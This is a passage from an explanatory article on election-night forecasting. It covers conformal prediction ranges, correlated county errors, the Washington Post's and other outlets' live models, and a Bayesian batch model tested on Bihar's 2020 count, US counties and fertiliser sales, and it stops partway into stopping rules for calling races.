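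The unadjusted ranges lost a lot of coverage each time the count moved into a new time zone, while the adaptive ones stayed close to 90% throughout. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker, ensuring only that the average miss rate after T counties is within 181/T of 10%. That allows anywhere from 4% to 16% for 3,000 counties, and any miss rate at all for 150. The method also updates one county at a time, whereas real results often arrive in large batches.

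Both experiments replayed the count in an artificial order, so they do not measure the Post's actual coverage in 2020. In real counts, urban and rural counties in the same time zone also report at different times, which neither replay included.

### Why errors in different places move together

Correct ranges for counties do not guarantee a correct range for the state. Suppose a state has 64 counties, each with a range that is right nine times out of ten. If the errors are independent, about six ranges will be wrong on a typical night, some too high and some too low, and the errors will mostly cancel out in the state total. County coverage is still 90% if the errors are perfectly correlated, but then all 64 ranges will be wrong in the same direction on one night in ten.

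Errors in different counties are correlated because their causes extend beyond one county. As Bronner and colleagues noted, whatever brings out voters in one precinct probably brings them out in others nearby, and perhaps across the whole election. If a model underestimates how far graduates have moved towards one party, it will be wrong in every county with many graduates.

For n counties of equal size, each with an error of standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ between any two, the error in the state's average has a standard deviation of

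σ × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n].

If the errors in 64 counties are independent and each has a standard deviation σ of 4 points, their average has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A correlation ρ of only 0.25 between the errors raises this to 2.05 points, about four times as much. Extra counties would barely help because the figure cannot fall below σ√ρ, which is 2 points here. The correlation does not change the standard deviation of a single county's error, so a forecaster interested in only one county can ignore ρ.

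Correlation between races also affects the chance of controlling a legislature. On the afternoon of 3 November 2026, before any returns, *Election Night 2026* (Dube, 2026) gave Democrats a 75.5% chance of winning at least 51 Senate seats and an expected total of 52.3. If the races were independent, the chances it published for each one would imply a standard deviation of about 1.6 seats and an 87% chance of a majority. The published 75.5% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.6 seats. Allowing for correlation cut the Democrats' chance of a majority by almost 12 percentage points without changing their expected number of seats.

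### The Post's 2024 model

The Post's earlier conformal model combined county projections into state projections by assuming that all county errors followed a joint bell curve with the same correlation between every pair. Cherian, Bronner and Candès call that model unstable in *Election modeling in 2024*. They compared the county swings of 2008–2012 with those of 2012–2016 and found that the pattern of errors changes between elections, so a correlation estimated from one election may be wrong for the next. They also tried standard statistical methods for data that vary by place and time, but the resulting ranges had poor coverage, which they attribute to the bell-curve assumption.

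Their replacement predicts two things for each county: its final margin Y, and a turnout factor Z, the two-party vote divided by the same figure last time. If w is the county's previous two-party vote, the state margin is

Σ wYZ / Σ wZ.

For example, suppose a county that cast 100,000 votes last time has a turnout factor of 0.9 and a Democratic margin of 20 points, which gives the Democrat a lead of 18,000 votes. A second county cast 300,000 votes last time and has a turnout factor of 1.0 and a Republican margin of 4 points, which gives the Republican a lead of 12,000 votes. Across both counties, the Democrat leads by 6,000 votes out of 390,000, or 1.5 points. If the first county's turnout factor is only 0.6, the race is tied.

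The model combines two predictions of each margin. One comes from a regression on the finished counties, using their previous margins, racial composition and education levels. It is a ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients to limit how much a few unusual counties can affect the fit. The computer sets the penalty's strength by testing different values on counties left out of the fit. The model matters most early in the night, when only about 250 counties have finished and the AP's data may contain errors.

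The other prediction, for counties that have nearly finished counting, starts from the current margin and corrects for the direction in which the last votes usually move it. Cherian and colleagues found that this late movement is predictable within a state because its counties follow the same voting rules. They estimate this movement from how the margin changes as counties approach 100% of the expected vote.

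To combine the predictions from the regression and the corrected count, the model weights each by the other's error variance, so the more precise one counts for more. Suppose the regression predicts a margin of 4 points with a standard deviation of 6, and the corrected count predicts 10 points with a standard deviation of 2. The weights are 4/40 and 36/40, so the combined prediction is 9.4 points. If the two errors are independent, these weights give the smallest possible variance, and the standard deviation falls to 1.9 points.

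The range for the state comes from simulated errors:

1. Leave out each finished county in turn, refit the model without it, and record how wrong the prediction for that county is. These leave-one-out residuals are more realistic than ordinary ones because the model has not already seen the answer.
2. Use conformal prediction to estimate the full distribution of these errors, from the 1st to the 99th percentile. Do this separately for groups of counties that have historically differed in how predictable they are.
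3. Create many artificial election nights by drawing from the errors at random, with replacement, and adding them to the predictions for the finished counties. This is a bootstrap, like the one that some of Mexico's quick-count statisticians used.
4. Refit the model on each artificial night and draw new errors for the uncounted counties.
5. On each night, subtract the state margin that the refitted model predicts from the artificial final margin. Add the 5th and 95th percentiles of these differences to the real projection to get the 90% interval.

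If the projection is a one-point Democratic lead and the percentiles are −2.5 and +3.5, the interval runs from a Republican lead of 1.5 points to a Democratic lead of 4.5.

This procedure creates correlated errors without assuming one fixed correlation. If an artificial set of finished counties exaggerates the effect of education, the refitted model will be wrong in the same direction in every uncounted county with many graduates. The procedure treats the remaining county errors as independent. They could be correlated if, say, a storm cuts turnout in neighbouring counties that have yet to report, since none of the model's variables would account for it. The conformal guarantee applies to individual counties under exchangeability, not to the state total, so the 90% for a state is an approximation that only results from many election nights could confirm.

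Staff can also use their own judgement to exclude counties with an implausible change in turnout or margin, keep whole states out of the software's model, and override its conclusion about who has won a state.

### Publishing ranges and live probabilities

In October 2020 the Post decided to show readers where the count was heading without naming winners. Its director of engineering, Jeremy Bowers, said the tool was "not designed to call races or predict outcomes", according to Axios' *The Washington Post won't predict the election outcome* (2020). Each candidate had a bar that was solid for the votes already counted and faded through the range of likely totals. The Post left out the average prediction because researchers had told Bronner that people who see an average tend to ignore the uncertainty around it.

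This did not entirely remove the risk of misleading readers. Bronner worried that the election would come down to one state and that the page would show a wrong prediction for days. For several days the model strongly favoured Biden in Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania, and he won all three. Readers can easily mistake a range that lies wholly on one side of a tie for a call, but if a 90% interval only just excludes a tie, the leader's probability of winning is only about 95%.

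The New York Times published win probabilities on a dial known as the needle. According to Quartz, the needle showed an 85% chance of a Hillary Clinton win at the start of election night in 2016 and a 95% chance of a Donald Trump win by 10 p.m. A large move is not in itself an error, although many people ridiculed the needle for this one. If a live probability is well calibrated at every moment, a candidate who starts at 15% has at most a 15/95 chance, or about 16%, of ever reaching 95%. This limit follows from the theorem of Ville's that also supports confidence sequences. The 2016 reversal was therefore unusual but well within what a calibrated forecast could produce.

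The same theorem gives a way to test the display over many races. Of the candidates who reach a 95% chance of winning, no more than one in ten should later drop to 50%. If more do, the display is overconfident.

In 2020 the Times ran needles only for Florida, Georgia and North Carolina, battlegrounds where it could get the data it needed, according to FlowingData (2020). Poynter (2024) credited a refined version with correctly calling a volatile Senate race in Alabama in 2017. Before the 2024 election the deputy graphics editor, Wilson Andrews, told the Reuters Institute's *Moving the needle* (2024) that the team would publish a forecast only if it had enough data to be confident in it. A strike by the paper's technology staff then made it uncertain whether the needle would run. TheWrap reported that it went live at about 8:30 p.m. and called the race "a tossup" while estimating 279 electoral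 votes for Trump. He finished with 312. The estimate was only nine votes more than a candidate needs to win, which is compatible with a toss-up, but readers who looked only at that number would have missed the uncertainty.

For the November 2026 midterms, *Election Night 2026* (Morris, 2026) started from 40,000 simulated outcomes, each covering every Senate and House race. As results came in, it gave more weight to the simulations that agreed with them. Suppose Democrats win state B in half of all the simulations, but in 70% of those where they do unusually well in state A. A strong result in A then raises their estimated chance in B to about 70% before B has counted a vote. The correlations between races come from the simulations, so the estimates can mislead if few simulations resemble the actual pattern of results.

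Morris's model also kept counted votes fixed and projected only the remainder, without extrapolating from a race's running total. It learned from counties that had finished counting and, in states that count quickly, from counties where at least 95% of the expected vote was in and the count had stopped changing. If a county was due to report a large batch of centrally counted ballots late, the model used the forecast for races with many of those ballots until the batch arrived. Akashic's *2026 election night, live* avoided the problem by publishing no probabilities.

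Published ranges differ in how likely they are to contain the final result. Morris gave a 95% range for the final margin. Dube's page showed a Democratic lead of 7.9 points, plus or minus 4.9, in Georgia's Senate race, with a 95% chance of a Democratic win. Those numbers are consistent only if 4.9 points is about one standard deviation, in which case the range should contain the result only about two thirds of the time. A reader who took it for a 95% range would put the chance of a Democratic win at 99.9%, and would expect an upset in about one in a thousand such races instead of one in twenty.

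## Predicting from the batches alone

The models at NBC, the Washington Post and the CSIR all compare the current count with outside data, such as past results or each county's demographics. A forecaster without such data can still learn from how much a candidate's share varies between batches. If the share has stayed between 51% and 53% in every batch so far, a sharp drop in the remaining batches is less likely than if the share has ranged from 30% to 70%.

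In *Forecasting Elections from Partial Information Using a Bayesian Model*, Deb, Roy and Das (2024) built a model on this idea for Indian elections. They also proposed using it for annual market shares.

Indian officials count each constituency's votes in rounds and publish the result of each. A round usually covers the voting machines from a fixed number of polling stations, according to Business Today's *How votes are counted in India* (2026). The Election Commission of India's *Handbook for Counting Agent* (2023) normally allows at most 14 counting tables in a hall, plus one for the official in charge. The number of rounds is the number of polling stations divided by the number of tables, according to *Technology in Counting and Decleration* (2024), a training presentation from Delhi's chief electoral officer. A constituency with 420 stations and 14 tables needs 30 rounds.

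Because the rounds come from different places, their results can differ a lot. The two main alliances in the state of Bihar in 2020 were the National Democratic Alliance (NDA) and the Mahagathbandhan (MGB). In the Hilsa constituency, the NDA led in three of the first ten rounds and the MGB in the other seven. The MGB stayed ahead in the running total until the last of 33 rounds, when the NDA overtook it and won by 12 votes.

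### A fixed share and a random disturbance

Deb and colleagues assume that a candidate's share in batch j is p + εⱼ, where p is the same in every batch and εⱼ is a random disturbance that averages zero and is independent from batch to batch. Within a batch, the candidates' disturbances add up to zero because their shares must total 100%. Once the shares are set, they treat each vote as an independent draw with those probabilities. The counts then follow a multinomial distribution, which extends repeated coin-tossing to more than two outcomes.

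A candidate's count in a batch of n votes therefore varies for two reasons:

- For a given share, chance produces a variance of n(p + ε)(1 − p − ε). Averaged over all possible disturbances, this is n[p(1 − p) − Var(ε)].
- The expected count, n(p + ε), itself changes with the disturbance. Its variance is n²Var(ε).

Adding the two gives np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)Var(ε). The batches are independent, so their variances add up too. After N votes in several batches, the variance of the cumulative count Y is

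Var(Y) = Np(1 − p) + Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1)Var(εᵢ).

A model of independent votes with constant shares has only the first term. The second comes from variation between batches and is often far larger because it grows with the square of the batch size. Suppose a constituency has 32 rounds of 5,400 votes, a candidate's underlying share is 50%, and the disturbances have a standard deviation of 5 points. The first term is 43,200 and the second is about 2.33 million. The standard deviation of the candidate's total is about 1,540 votes (0.89 points) with both terms, compared with 208 votes (0.12 points) with the first term alone.

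That difference can make a near-certain call doubtful. Suppose a candidate leads by 52% to 48% after 16 of the 32 rounds. To win, the trailing candidate needs more than 52% of the remaining votes, a gain of over 4 points on the first half. If votes were independent, the difference between the two halves would have a standard error of 0.24 points, so a gain that large would be more than 16 standard errors and practically impossible. With disturbances of 5 points, the standard error is 1.8 points and the leader's win probability is about 98.7%, short of the networks' 99.5%.

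Deb and colleagues report that a model with the same shares in every batch did much worse on their data, although they give no figures.

### From batches to a win probability

The amount of random variation in a share depends on the share itself. In a batch of 5,400 votes, chance gives a candidate on 50% a standard deviation of 0.68 points, and one on 5% a standard deviation of only 0.30. To even this out, the model converts each share p̂ to

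L = arcsin[(2p̂ − 1)/(1 + 0.75/n)].

The denominator is a small correction that hardly matters for large batches. A share of 50% becomes 0, and 48% becomes about −0.04. On the new scale, chance produces a standard deviation of about 1/√n whatever the share, so one formula works for strong and weak candidates. Deb and colleagues found that the model predicts almost as well without this change of scale.

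The transformed shares in each batch then follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance Σ/(n + 0.5). Here μ is the underlying support of each candidate, and Σ is a table of variances and covariances that describes how much the shares vary. It includes covariances because a good round for one candidate is usually a bad one for another. If chance were the only source of variation, the variances in Σ would equal 1. In the example with 5-point disturbances, they would be about 55.

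The forecaster knows neither μ nor Σ. A Bayesian forecaster therefore starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the values plausible before the count begins, and revises it as results come in. For Bihar, the prior for μ was centred on the alliances' shares at the previous election. This prior matters little once counting starts because a single round of several thousand votes outweighs it many times over. The prior for Σ was an inverse Wishart distribution, a standard choice for tables of covariances because it simplifies the later calculations.

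There is no simple formula for the revised distribution, so the computer draws values from it by Gibbs sampling, which updates one unknown at a time:

1. Take the current value of μ and draw a plausible Σ that fits the counted batches.
2. Draw a plausible value for how far μ may lie from its prior centre.
3. Use both to draw a new μ, then return to step 1.

After many repetitions, the draws represent the combinations of μ and Σ that are compatible with the data. Deb and colleagues ran several such chains from different starting points and kept draws only after the differences between chains were about as small as those within each chain.

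The last stage predicts the remaining batches. For each batch, the computer draws transformed shares from a bell curve centred on the average μ. The curve's variance is the average Σ divided by the size of the batch, plus the uncertainty about μ. The computer turns these shares back into votes and adds them to the counted votes. If a candidate finishes first in 9,950 of 10,000 simulated totals, that candidate's win probability is 99.5%.

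Since the disturbances average zero, the central forecast is that the remaining votes will divide like the counted ones. In Agiaon, another constituency in Bihar, the leader was 21,498 votes ahead with 50.9% counted. Scaling that lead up in proportion gives a final margin of 42,236, close to the model's prediction of 42,268. Unlike simple scaling, the model also estimates how uncertain the forecast is.

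That estimate can be too small early in the count for two reasons. One is the prior for Σ, which acts like a few extra batches with almost no variation between them. With the settings for Bihar, when between-batch variation is large, the estimated variance would average only about half its true value after three rounds and 88% after sixteen.

The simulation could also go wrong in how it treats μ. An error in μ shifts every remaining batch in the same direction, like correlated errors between counties. If the simulation drew this error separately for each batch, the errors would partly cancel. After three of 25 equal batches, its range for the remaining votes would then be two and a half times too narrow. Deb and colleagues give the variance for a single future batch but do not explain how they linked the batches.

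### Simulated elections

Deb and colleagues tested the model on simulated elections with three or five candidates and 25 or 50 batches. Some elections had constant shares, and others had disturbances that were either independent or correlated between candidates. The calling rule required a win probability of at least 99.5% and a predicted final lead of more than 5% of the remaining votes.

One set of simulations had three candidates and 25 batches of about 5,000 votes. Each cell below gives the percentages of elections with a right call, a wrong call and no call.

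| Lead in underlying support | Constant shares | Independent disturbances | Correlated disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 96 / 4 / 0 | 64.5 / 30.5 / 5 | 48 / 34 / 18 |
| 5 points | 100 / 0 / 0 | 76 / 22.5 / 1.5 | 63.5 / 21 / 15.5 |
| 10 points | 100 / 0 / 0 | 89.5 / 10 / 0.5 | 68 / 16.5 / 15.5 |
| 25 points | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 74.5 / 8.5 / 17 |

With independent disturbances and a one-point lead, 30.5% of the elections ended in a wrong call despite the 99.5% requirement, which amounts to almost a third of all calls made. The wrong calls came on average after 14% of the votes, or three to four batches, and the right ones after 22%. A few batches can easily be similar by chance, which leaves the model with little evidence of how much the rest may differ.

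A 99.5% rule can fail more often than once in 200 calls when the test includes only very close races. A fairer test of calibration uses simulations with random underlying support for the candidates, which mix close and lopsided races. In such simulations, with five candidates and 50 batches of 5,000 votes, the method made wrong calls in 0.25% of elections when shares were constant across batches, 3.25% when they had independent disturbances and 14.2% when the disturbances were correlated. As a share of the calls made, those are about 0.3%, 3.4% and 20%, so the rule met its 0.5% error limit only when shares did not vary between batches.

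Even for the results with constant shares, it is unclear how the researchers applied the rule. A candidate on course to win by 1% of all votes can lead by more than 5% of the remaining votes only when less than a fifth of the count remains. Yet in the one-point races with constant shares, the correct calls came after 14% of the votes on average. That test must have used the win probability alone, or a looser version of the lead condition. But the calls also came too early for the win probability to reach 99.5%, which takes a lead of about 2.6 standard errors. After three batches, a one-point lead is about 1.5 standard errors.

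### Whether the disturbances shrink as assumed

The model's theory assumes that the standard deviation of the disturbances shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as batches grow, so that batches 100 times larger have disturbances ten times smaller. The second term in the variance formula then grows only in proportion to n, like the first.

For the simulations, Deb and colleagues drew the disturbances from a bell curve whose dispersion matrix was n^(−0.5) times a fixed matrix. They wrote that this satisfied the assumption, but it does not, because a dispersion matrix contains variances. A variance of n^(−0.5) means a standard deviation of n^(−0.25), which shrinks much more slowly as n grows. Making the batches 100 times larger reduces the disturbances by a factor of only 3.2. For batches of 5,000 votes, the standard deviation is 11.9 points, but it would be 1.4 points if n^(−0.5) were the standard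 deviation.

The researchers might have described the matrix wrongly but run the simulations as the theory requires. Their published errors make this unlikely. After k of K equal batches, a forecast that extends the average so far should have a typical error of

σ × √[(K − k)/(Kk)],

where σ is the standard deviation of a candidate's share from batch to batch. With independent disturbances and 50 batches of 50,000 votes, the reported error was 1.95 points after five batches and 0.63 after 25. These imply values for σ of 4.6 and 4.5 points, and the errors at three other stages give nearly the same answer. A standard deviation of n^(−0.5) would be only 0.45 points. The formula n^(−0.25) gives 6.7 points, and the actual figure is lower probably because the researchers excluded disturbances that would push a share below 0% or above 100%.

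The same calculation gives a σ of about 10 points for the elections with correlated disturbances. Their batches varied more than twice as much, which may explain the method's worse performance there better than the correlation does.

The simulations with disturbances therefore test the model under harder conditions than the theory covers. For a single Indian constituency, breaking the assumption may matter little, because most rounds are of similar size and the model estimates their variation from the rounds already counted. It becomes a serious problem when some batches are hundreds of times larger than others.

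### Bihar in 2020

Bihar's legislative assembly has 243 seats, one for each constituency. Firstpost's *Bihar election results* (2020) gives 125 to the NDA and 110 to the MGB, which leaves eight for everyone else. The first version of *Forecasting Elections from Partial Information Using a Bayesian Model* (2021) gives the NDA 225, which must be a misprint because the two alliances together would then have more seats than the assembly has.

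Deb and colleagues ran their model on the round-by-round results of every constituency. They combined all other parties into a third category and left out the few postal votes. An average constituency had 172,480 votes, and the number of rounds ranged from 25 to 51. The method could make a call only after half the votes had been counted. At that point, the required predicted lead works out to about 4,300 votes in an average constituency.

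The method called 227 constituencies correctly and 14 wrongly, and never made a call in the other two.

| Final margin in votes | Constituencies | Right | Wrong | Never called | Average share counted at the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | 23 | 16 | 5 | 2 | 68.0% |
| 2,000–5,000 | 29 | 25 | 4 | 0 | 74.1% |
| 5,000–10,000 | 34 | 30 | 4 | 0 | 60.5% |
| 10,000–20,000 | 74 | 73 | 1 | 0 | 55.2% |
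| Over 20,000 | 83 | 83 | 0 | 0 | 51.9% |

The rule was right in 93% of constituencies, but most of them were not close. If its calls had really been 99.5% certain, about one of the 241 should have been wrong, but 14 were. In the constituencies that finished within 5,000 votes, nine of the 50 calls were wrong.

Twelve of the 14 wrong calls came with between 46% and 50% of the votes still uncounted, almost as soon as the rules allowed a call. In Dhauraiya, the method called the race for a candidate who was 9,155 votes ahead, predicting a win by 18,294, but that candidate lost by 2,687. The NDA had only three seats more than the 122 needed for a majority, so a few wrong calls against it would have been enough for the method to predict the wrong state government.

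The researchers then repeated the exercise with different minimum shares of the vote. The last column below gives wrong calls as a percentage of all calls.

| Minimum share counted | Right | Wrong | Never called | Calls that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 182 | 61 | 0 | 25.1% |
| 30% | 215 | 28 | 0 | 11.5% |
| 50% | 227 | 14 | 2 | 5.8% |
| 60% | 234 | 7 | 2 | 2.9% |
| 70% | 235 | 4 | 4 | 1.7% |
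| 80% | 235 | 3 | 5 | 1.3% |
| 90% | 235 | 1 | 7 | 0.4% |

The 2021 version had 216 correct calls at the 30% minimum, one more than the published paper. If the win probabilities were well calibrated, no more than about 0.5% of the calls should be wrong in any row. The method achieved this only with at least 90% counted, where the error rate depends on a single wrong call. At lower minimums, the minimum itself prevented many of the wrong calls that the 99.5% requirement should have prevented. Raising the minimum from 50% to 60% halved the number of wrong calls without leaving any more constituencies uncalled.

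### What changed when the rounds were reshuffled

The model treats the rounds as interchangeable, so its forecasts should be equally reliable whatever order the rounds come in. To test this, Deb and colleagues shuffled the rounds from each of four constituencies many times and applied the method to each new sequence.

| Constituency | Final margin | Call in the real order | Right when reshuffled | Wrong | No call |
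|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balrampur | 53,078 | right | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Baisi | 16,312 | wrong | 99.97% | 0.03% | 0% |
| Barbigha | 238 | none | 17.19% | 12.28% | 70.53% |
| Hilsa | 13 | wrong | 12.57% | 14.87% | 72.55% |

Hilsa's margin here is 13 instead of 12 because the analysis left out postal votes. The wrong calls in Hilsa and Barbigha are unsurprising because, when the final margin is that small, a misleading lead partway through the count is about as likely to favour either side. The method usually made no call in races this close.

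Baisi is much more informative. In the real count, after 15 of 30 rounds and with 46.6% of the votes remaining, the method called the race for a candidate who led by 6,761 votes. Another candidate won by 16,312, so the winner must have gained at least 23,073 votes on the early leader during the rest of the count. In a constituency of average size, that would be a lead of about 29 points among the remaining votes, after the winner had trailed by at least 7 points among those already counted.

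With the same votes in random order, the method was right 99.97% of the time, so it was the order of the votes that made Baisi hard to predict. Deb and colleagues conclude that the rounds probably do not come in random order. Baisi is slightly weaker evidence for this than the 0.03% error rate suggests, since the researchers chose it because the original call was wrong. If all 243 constituencies had the same 0.03% chance of a wrong call, at least one call would be wrong in about 7% of elections.

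A likely explanation is that nearby polling stations are counted in the same round or in consecutive ones. The model would then treat several rounds from similar villages as separate pieces of evidence. In the earlier example, a candidate leads 52% to 48% at halfway, and the 5-point disturbances are independent. If each run of four rounds shares the same disturbance instead, sixteen rounds are only as informative as four. The standard error doubles to about 3.5 points, and the leader's win probability falls from 98.7% to 87%.

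The test does not show how many of the 14 wrong calls were due to the counting order and how many to a model that is overconfident in any order. Reshuffling all 243 constituencies would help separate the two. A forecaster who knew which stations were in each round could also look for an order effect during the count by checking whether the remaining stations had usually voted differently from those already counted.

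### American counties in random order

Random order is not enough if the batches differ greatly in size. Deb and colleagues applied the method to 11 swing states in the 2020 presidential election, with each county as a batch. They did not have the order in which the counties reported, so they tried 100 random orders for each state. They kept the minimum of half the vote and the same calling rule.

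In Florida, New Hampshire, Nevada and Texas, at least 96% of the runs ended in a right call. The other seven states did worse.

| State | Final lead | Right | Wrong | No call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 0.3 points | 59% | 40% | 1% |
| Arizona | 0.3 points | 60% | 1% | 39% |
| Wisconsin | 0.6 points | 54% | 45% | 1% |
| Pennsylvania | 1.2 points | 54% | 42% | 4% |
| North Carolina | 1.3 points | 74% | 25% | 1% |
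| Michigan | 2.8 points | 72% | 28% | 0% |
| Minnesota | 7.1 points | 82% | 18% | 0% |

Close results alone cannot explain these errors. Wrong calls were far more common in Minnesota than in Arizona, even though Minnesota's lead was more than 20 times Arizona's in percentage points. In Minnesota, Michigan, Georgia and Wisconsin, a couple of counties with very large Democratic leads decided the result. If those counties came late in the random order, the earlier counties pointed to the wrong winner.

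Arizona probably avoided this because Maricopa County casts about three fifths of the state's votes. The method could not make a call until half of the state's votes were in, so it always had to wait for votes from Maricopa.

The model's assumption about batch size makes its predictions especially prone to error when some counties are large. For example, a state might have one city county that casts a million votes, 60% of them Democratic, and fifty smaller counties that cast 24,000 votes each, on average 45% of them Democratic. The Democrat wins the state with 51.8%. If the city is among the last to report, the halfway count comes entirely from small counties, and the Republican leads by about 110,000 votes.

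Suppose the small counties' shares vary with a standard deviation of 8 points. Because the model scales the standard deviation in proportion to 1/√n, it gives the city one of 8 × √(24,000/1,000,000), or about 1.2 points. The city's actual share is 15 points above the small counties' average, or 12 of these standard deviations. The model would therefore give the Republican a win probability of almost 100%.

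The previous election's county results would prevent most of this error, since they would show that the city votes differently. Deb and colleagues recognise that their assumption of similar disturbances everywhere may fail in such states. They expect that covariates, which are facts about each batch such as its location or its residents' incomes, would improve the forecasts. Their framework can include covariates, but they left that for later work.

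### Market shares of fertiliser

Before the researchers used American counties as their second example, the 2021 version of *Forecasting Elections from Partial Information Using a Bayesian Model* tested the model on six fertiliser products sold by Yara India in 2020. The aim was to predict each product's share of the year's sales from sales in the weeks so far. The method made a forecast final, rather than naming a winner, once there was 99.5% confidence that the annual share would be within 0.5 percentage points of the prediction.

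The method reached that confidence after five weeks for one product but took 51 weeks for another. The error formula from the simulations helps explain the difference. Suppose a year has 52 weeks with equal sales and independent disturbances. For 99.5% confidence in a range of ±0.5 points, the standard error must be no more than 0.5/2.81, or about 0.18 points. A product whose share varies by about 0.4 points from week to week meets this condition after five weeks. One that needs 51 weeks must vary by 6 to 9 points, and for such a product the method gives the company almost no advance notice.

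One of the six forecasts was wrong by 0.83 points. If each had really had a 99.5% chance of being within half a point, the chance of at least one miss would have been at most 3%. Six products in one year are too few to measure a failure rate, but the result is in line with the overconfidence in Bihar.

The published paper no longer includes these data, but Deb and colleagues still propose the method for sales. They suggest a company could predict its annual market shares at least three to four months before the end of the year. They base this on the simulations, where the typical error fell below one point after 35 of 50 batches, even with correlated disturbances. That is a looser standard than half a point with 99.5% confidence. The prediction also assumes that the remaining months will resemble the earlier ones apart from random disturbances.

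Sales data arrive in calendar order, which can affect a forecast just as the counting order can. Suppose a fertiliser for autumn crops accounts for 10% of sales in every week of the first half of the year and 20% in every week of the second. After 26 weeks, the model would predict an annual share of 10% with great confidence because the weekly figures had hardly varied. If total sales were equal in both halves, the actual share would be 15%. Reshuffling the weeks would make the forecast look excellent, as it did in Baisi, but a company has to forecast from the weeks in their real order. It needs last year's seasonal pattern, or information about planting dates, to anticipate the change.

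The size of the remaining batches is also harder to predict for sales than for votes. The model requires the number of votes or units in each future batch. When this is unknown, Deb and colleagues propose using the average batch size so far. If the second half of the year brings in 60% of sales instead of 50%, the autumn fertiliser's annual share rises from 15% to 16%.

A manufacturer deciding how much to produce needs to forecast the size of the market as well as the share, because even a perfect forecast of share doesn't determine the quantity. With a share between 14.5% and 15.5%, the quantity could be as low as 116,000 tonnes in a market of 800,000 tonnes, or as high as 186,000 tonnes in a market of 1.2 million.

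## Deciding when the evidence is enough to call

To decide when to call a race, a decision desk needs a stopping rule as well as a win probability. The rule is the condition that must hold before the desk names a winner. The right condition depends on how much harm a wrong call would do and how much harm would come from waiting.

### Weighing a wrong call against the wait

Let W be the cost of a wrong call and D the cost of waiting until the result is certain, and suppose that a correct call costs nothing. If the leader's win probability is p, a call made now has an expected cost of (1 − p)W, while waiting costs D. Calling is cheaper when

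(1 − p)W < D, which is the same as p > 1 − D/W.

For example, a news site might expect a wrong call to cost it $50,000 in cancelled subscriptions and waiting to cost $1,000 in lost readers. It should then call the race once the win probability is above 98%, or above 90% if waiting would cost $5,000.

The same formula gives W/D = 1/(1 − p), so a published threshold implies how many times as bad a wrong call is as waiting. NBC calls a race only when it is at least 99.5% confident, according to NBC Chicago's *How the NBC News Decision Desk Calls Races on Midterm Election Night* (2022). This threshold implies that a wrong call is 200 times as bad as waiting. Decision Desk HQ says it requires more than 99.9999%, which implies a ratio of at least a million. A desk may have picked its threshold without this calculation.

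Using one threshold for every race is hard to justify, because it assumes that the harm from a wrong call always bears the same ratio to the harm from a late one. A wrong call for president does more harm than one for a seat in a state legislature, and waiting does little harm in a state that will finish counting within the hour. The ratio can also differ between users of the same forecast. Decision Desk HQ notes that many users of its forecasts in financial services can act on lower confidence, earlier in the night. An investor who would lose ten times as much from a wrong bet as from a late one needs only 90% confidence to act.

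### The lead that a threshold requires

If forecast errors follow a bell curve, a 99.5% win probability requires a projected share about 2.58 standard deviations above 50%. In Trussler's simulated election night, the standard deviation of the error was 1.65 points at the first update and 0.34 at the seventeenth. A candidate would therefore have needed a projected 54.25% at the first update, a lead of 8.5 points over the opponent, but only 50.9% at the seventeenth, a lead of about 1.75 points.

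Before any returns arrived on 3 November 2026, Dube projected a 9.5-point Democratic lead in North Carolina's Senate race, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, and gave the Democrat a 98% chance of winning. A desk that required a 99.5% chance before calling the race would have needed a projected lead of 11.8 points.

The table's last column shows how often a call made exactly at the threshold would be wrong if the true standard deviation were 1.5 times the model's.

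| Threshold | Implied W/D | Standard deviations needed | Wrong calls if errors are 1.5 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 1.64 | 13.6% |
| 99% | 100 | 2.33 | 6.0% |
| 99.5% | 200 | 2.58 | 4.3% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 3.09 | 2.0% |
| 99.9999% | 1,000,000 | 4.75 | 0.08% |

Raising the confidence threshold from 99.5% to 99.9999% makes the permitted error rate 5,000 times smaller but less than doubles the required lead. The stricter threshold is also much more sensitive to a mistake in the standard deviation. If the true standard deviation is 50% larger than estimated, the rate of wrong calls rises from one in a million to about one in 1,300.

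No desk could confirm an error rate of one in a million from its own record. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than that, a desk would need to make about three million calls without a mistake, which would take 600 general elections with 5,000 races each. Decision Desk HQ has already withdrawn several calls, so its 99.9999% figure is better understood as a model's output than as a measured success rate.

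### When the cost of waiting builds up batch by batch

Comparing W with D covers only two choices, calling now or waiting until the end. A real desk can also wait for one more batch and then decide again, which is often better than either.

Suppose ten batches remain, waiting for each costs 1 unit, and a wrong call costs 1,000. Waiting to the end costs 10, so the simple rule is to call above 99%. The leader is now at 99.2%, which gives an immediate call an expected cost of 8. But suppose the next batch has a 90% chance of raising the win probability to 99.9% and a 10% chance of lowering it to 92.9%. If it rises, the desk calls, at an expected cost of 1. If it falls, the desk can wait for the other nine batches, at a cost of 9. The expected cost of waiting for one batch is therefore

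1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 2.8,

about a third of the cost of calling at once.

In general, let Vₖ(p) be the lowest expected cost when k batches remain and the leader's win probability is p. If c is the cost of waiting for one batch and p′ is the leader's win probability after it, then

Vₖ(p) = min{(1 − p)W, c + E[Vₖ₋₁(p′)]},

where E means the average over what the next batch may show. With no batches left, V₀ = 0 because the result is known. A computer can solve this by starting with the last batch and working backwards. Mathematicians call this kind of problem optimal stopping.

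The simple rule still gives a lower limit on the probability needed to call. A desk that waits for one batch can still wait for the rest, so the expected cost of waiting is at most D. A desk that minimises its expected cost will never call below 1 − D/W, but it will often wait when the probability is somewhat higher. The limit rises during the count because D shrinks. In the example, it is 99% with ten batches left and 99.9% with one left, when D is only 1 unit.

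### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known rule for making a decision while data are still coming in. His sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses by dividing the probability of the data under one by their probability under the other. Data collection stops as soon as this ratio is high enough or low enough to choose between them.

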